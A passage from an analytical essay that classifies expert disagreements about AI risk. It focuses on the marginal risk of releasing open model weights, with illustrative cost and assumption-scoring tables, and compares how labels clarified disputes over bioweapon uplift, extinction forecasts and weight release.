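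The gap may not always affect what people would do. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If both groups agreed with that, they could choose a policy while still disagreeing about the probability.

### The added risk of releasing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model and change it. Supporters of open release say it benefits innovation, competition and transparency, and distributes power more widely. They add that a release does little harm if it only matches what people can already get elsewhere.

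Critics stress that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can't recall every copy or make sure they all get safety updates. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) therefore recommends starting with restricted access and releasing the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. Restricted access would reveal some problems, but not those that arise only when people can modify the weights.

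Both sides can use the same measure. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus on judging openness by its marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. In simple form,

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm in the baseline.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) mentions two possible baselines, closed models and older technologies. A third is the set of open models that people can already download. Suppose that cyberattacks would cost €100 million a year without AI, €110 million with closed models only, and €130 million once existing open models are included. A new open model would bring the total to €132 million:

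| Baseline | Harm in the baseline | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Older technologies | €100 million | €32 million |
| Closed models only | €110 million | €22 million |
| Closed and existing open models | €130 million | €2 million |

The lowest figure best fits a decision by one company, because the company can't make the existing open models disappear. It is less suitable for a government setting a rule for all releases. If ten companies each add €2 million of harm, each can truthfully call its contribution small, although together they add €20 million.

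OpenAI faced this choice before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares the gpt-oss models with closed models and with three open ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could, but left the other open models unchanged. Like the high electrical loads in the power-line study, this cautious assumption probably overstates the added risk, since attackers could retrain the other models too.

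*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found too little research to determine the marginal risk of open models compared with older technologies. It also found that studies disagreed partly because they covered different parts of the problem and made different assumptions. Its framework has six steps: specify the threat, estimate the existing risk, examine existing defences, present evidence of the added risk, consider how hard that risk would be to defend against, and state the assumptions.

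That last step is a good place to use the method of Kloprogge and colleagues. The illustrative scores below run from 0 to 2, and low ones are again the warning signs:

| Assumption | Limits | Plausibility | Choice | Peers | Stakeholders | Interests | Average | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing open models are the right baseline | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The model stays as it was on release | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
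| One total can combine everyone's gains and losses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two assumptions have similar averages but need different treatment. The baseline is plausible, and practical limits hardly affect the choice. But good alternatives exist, and a company that wants to release its model has an interest in choosing the baseline that gives the lowest figure. Analysts should therefore report the result under several baselines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still don't compare models systematically with any baseline.

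The assumption that the model won't change is implausible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that later training can weaken a model's protections, and that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around its safeguards. It cites DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Analysts often assess the original model because they can't test every future version. The remedy is to test modified versions, as OpenAI did, and to repeat the assessment when tools or training methods improve.

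The third assumption hides who gains and who loses. Suppose a release earns small software companies €50 million and costs fraud victims €20 million. The net gain is €30 million, but the victims have good reason to object unless someone compensates them. Access raises a similar problem, because the same download that frees a hospital from depending on a foreign supplier may also let a criminal escape a company's monitoring. Two people who accept all the figures may still disagree about whether the hospital's independence is worth the extra crime.

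The dispute over whether to release model weights is probably mainly about values. People disagree about how to balance irreversible harm against wider access, and about who should bear the risk.

A second analyst could reasonably classify it as a disagreement about definitions, citing the finding by Kapoor and colleagues that studies differ in their assumptions. If one study uses closed models as the baseline and another uses existing open models, both can be right. This classification fits some disputes between researchers well, but it fits the policy dispute less well, because people could use separate terms for the two comparisons and still disagree about whether to allow the release.

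The dispute could also be classed as a disagreement about data, since so few evaluations include a baseline. Many critics might drop their objections if good measurements showed that a release added no risk under any baseline, even for modified versions. But the difference in values would remain if the measurements showed a moderate increase.

### Where the labels added information

The three disputes ended up with these labels, each with a reasonable alternative that would lead to a different next step:

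| Dispute | Label, and what to do next | Alternative, and what to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Help towards biological weapons | Model: repeat the trial with current models | Definition: agree on how large an increase counts as real help |
| Extinction caused by AI | Model: ask about the steps after powerful AI arrives | Ambiguity: discuss what each side assumes about how the world changes |
| Release of weights | Value: ask who should bear the risk | Definition: report the result under several baselines |

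For biological weapons, the proxy scores added the most. The trial and the written tests appear to conflict because they measure different things, and neither measures how much a current model would help someone make a weapon. The strengths added almost nothing. The label "model disagreement" is useful mainly as a warning that publishing the 2025 results more widely won't end the dispute.

Classifying the extinction forecasts by location showed that people who argue about whether powerful AI will arrive this century may be debating a point on which these two groups agreed. This was possible largely because the researchers asked about that step separately. An analyst with only the two overall forecasts, 0.12% and 20%, could not have filled in the matrix. Classifying them by level showed only that the distant future is hard to predict, which participants on both sides had already said.

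In the open-weights dispute, the separate scores were more informative than the finding that assumptions about marginal risk are value-laden, which was already well known. The scores distinguished a reasonable choice of baseline from an implausible assumption that nobody will modify the model. An analyst can correct that assumption without resolving any dispute about values. The label "value disagreement" was also useful, because both sides accept marginal risk as a measure and might otherwise expect better measurements to lead them to agree.

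The alternative labels are not a serious problem as long as people can follow both suggestions. Researchers repeating the biology trial, for instance, could first ask officials how large an increase in success they would count as real help. If the officials gave very different figures, the researchers would know before recruiting anyone that the result might not settle the argument.
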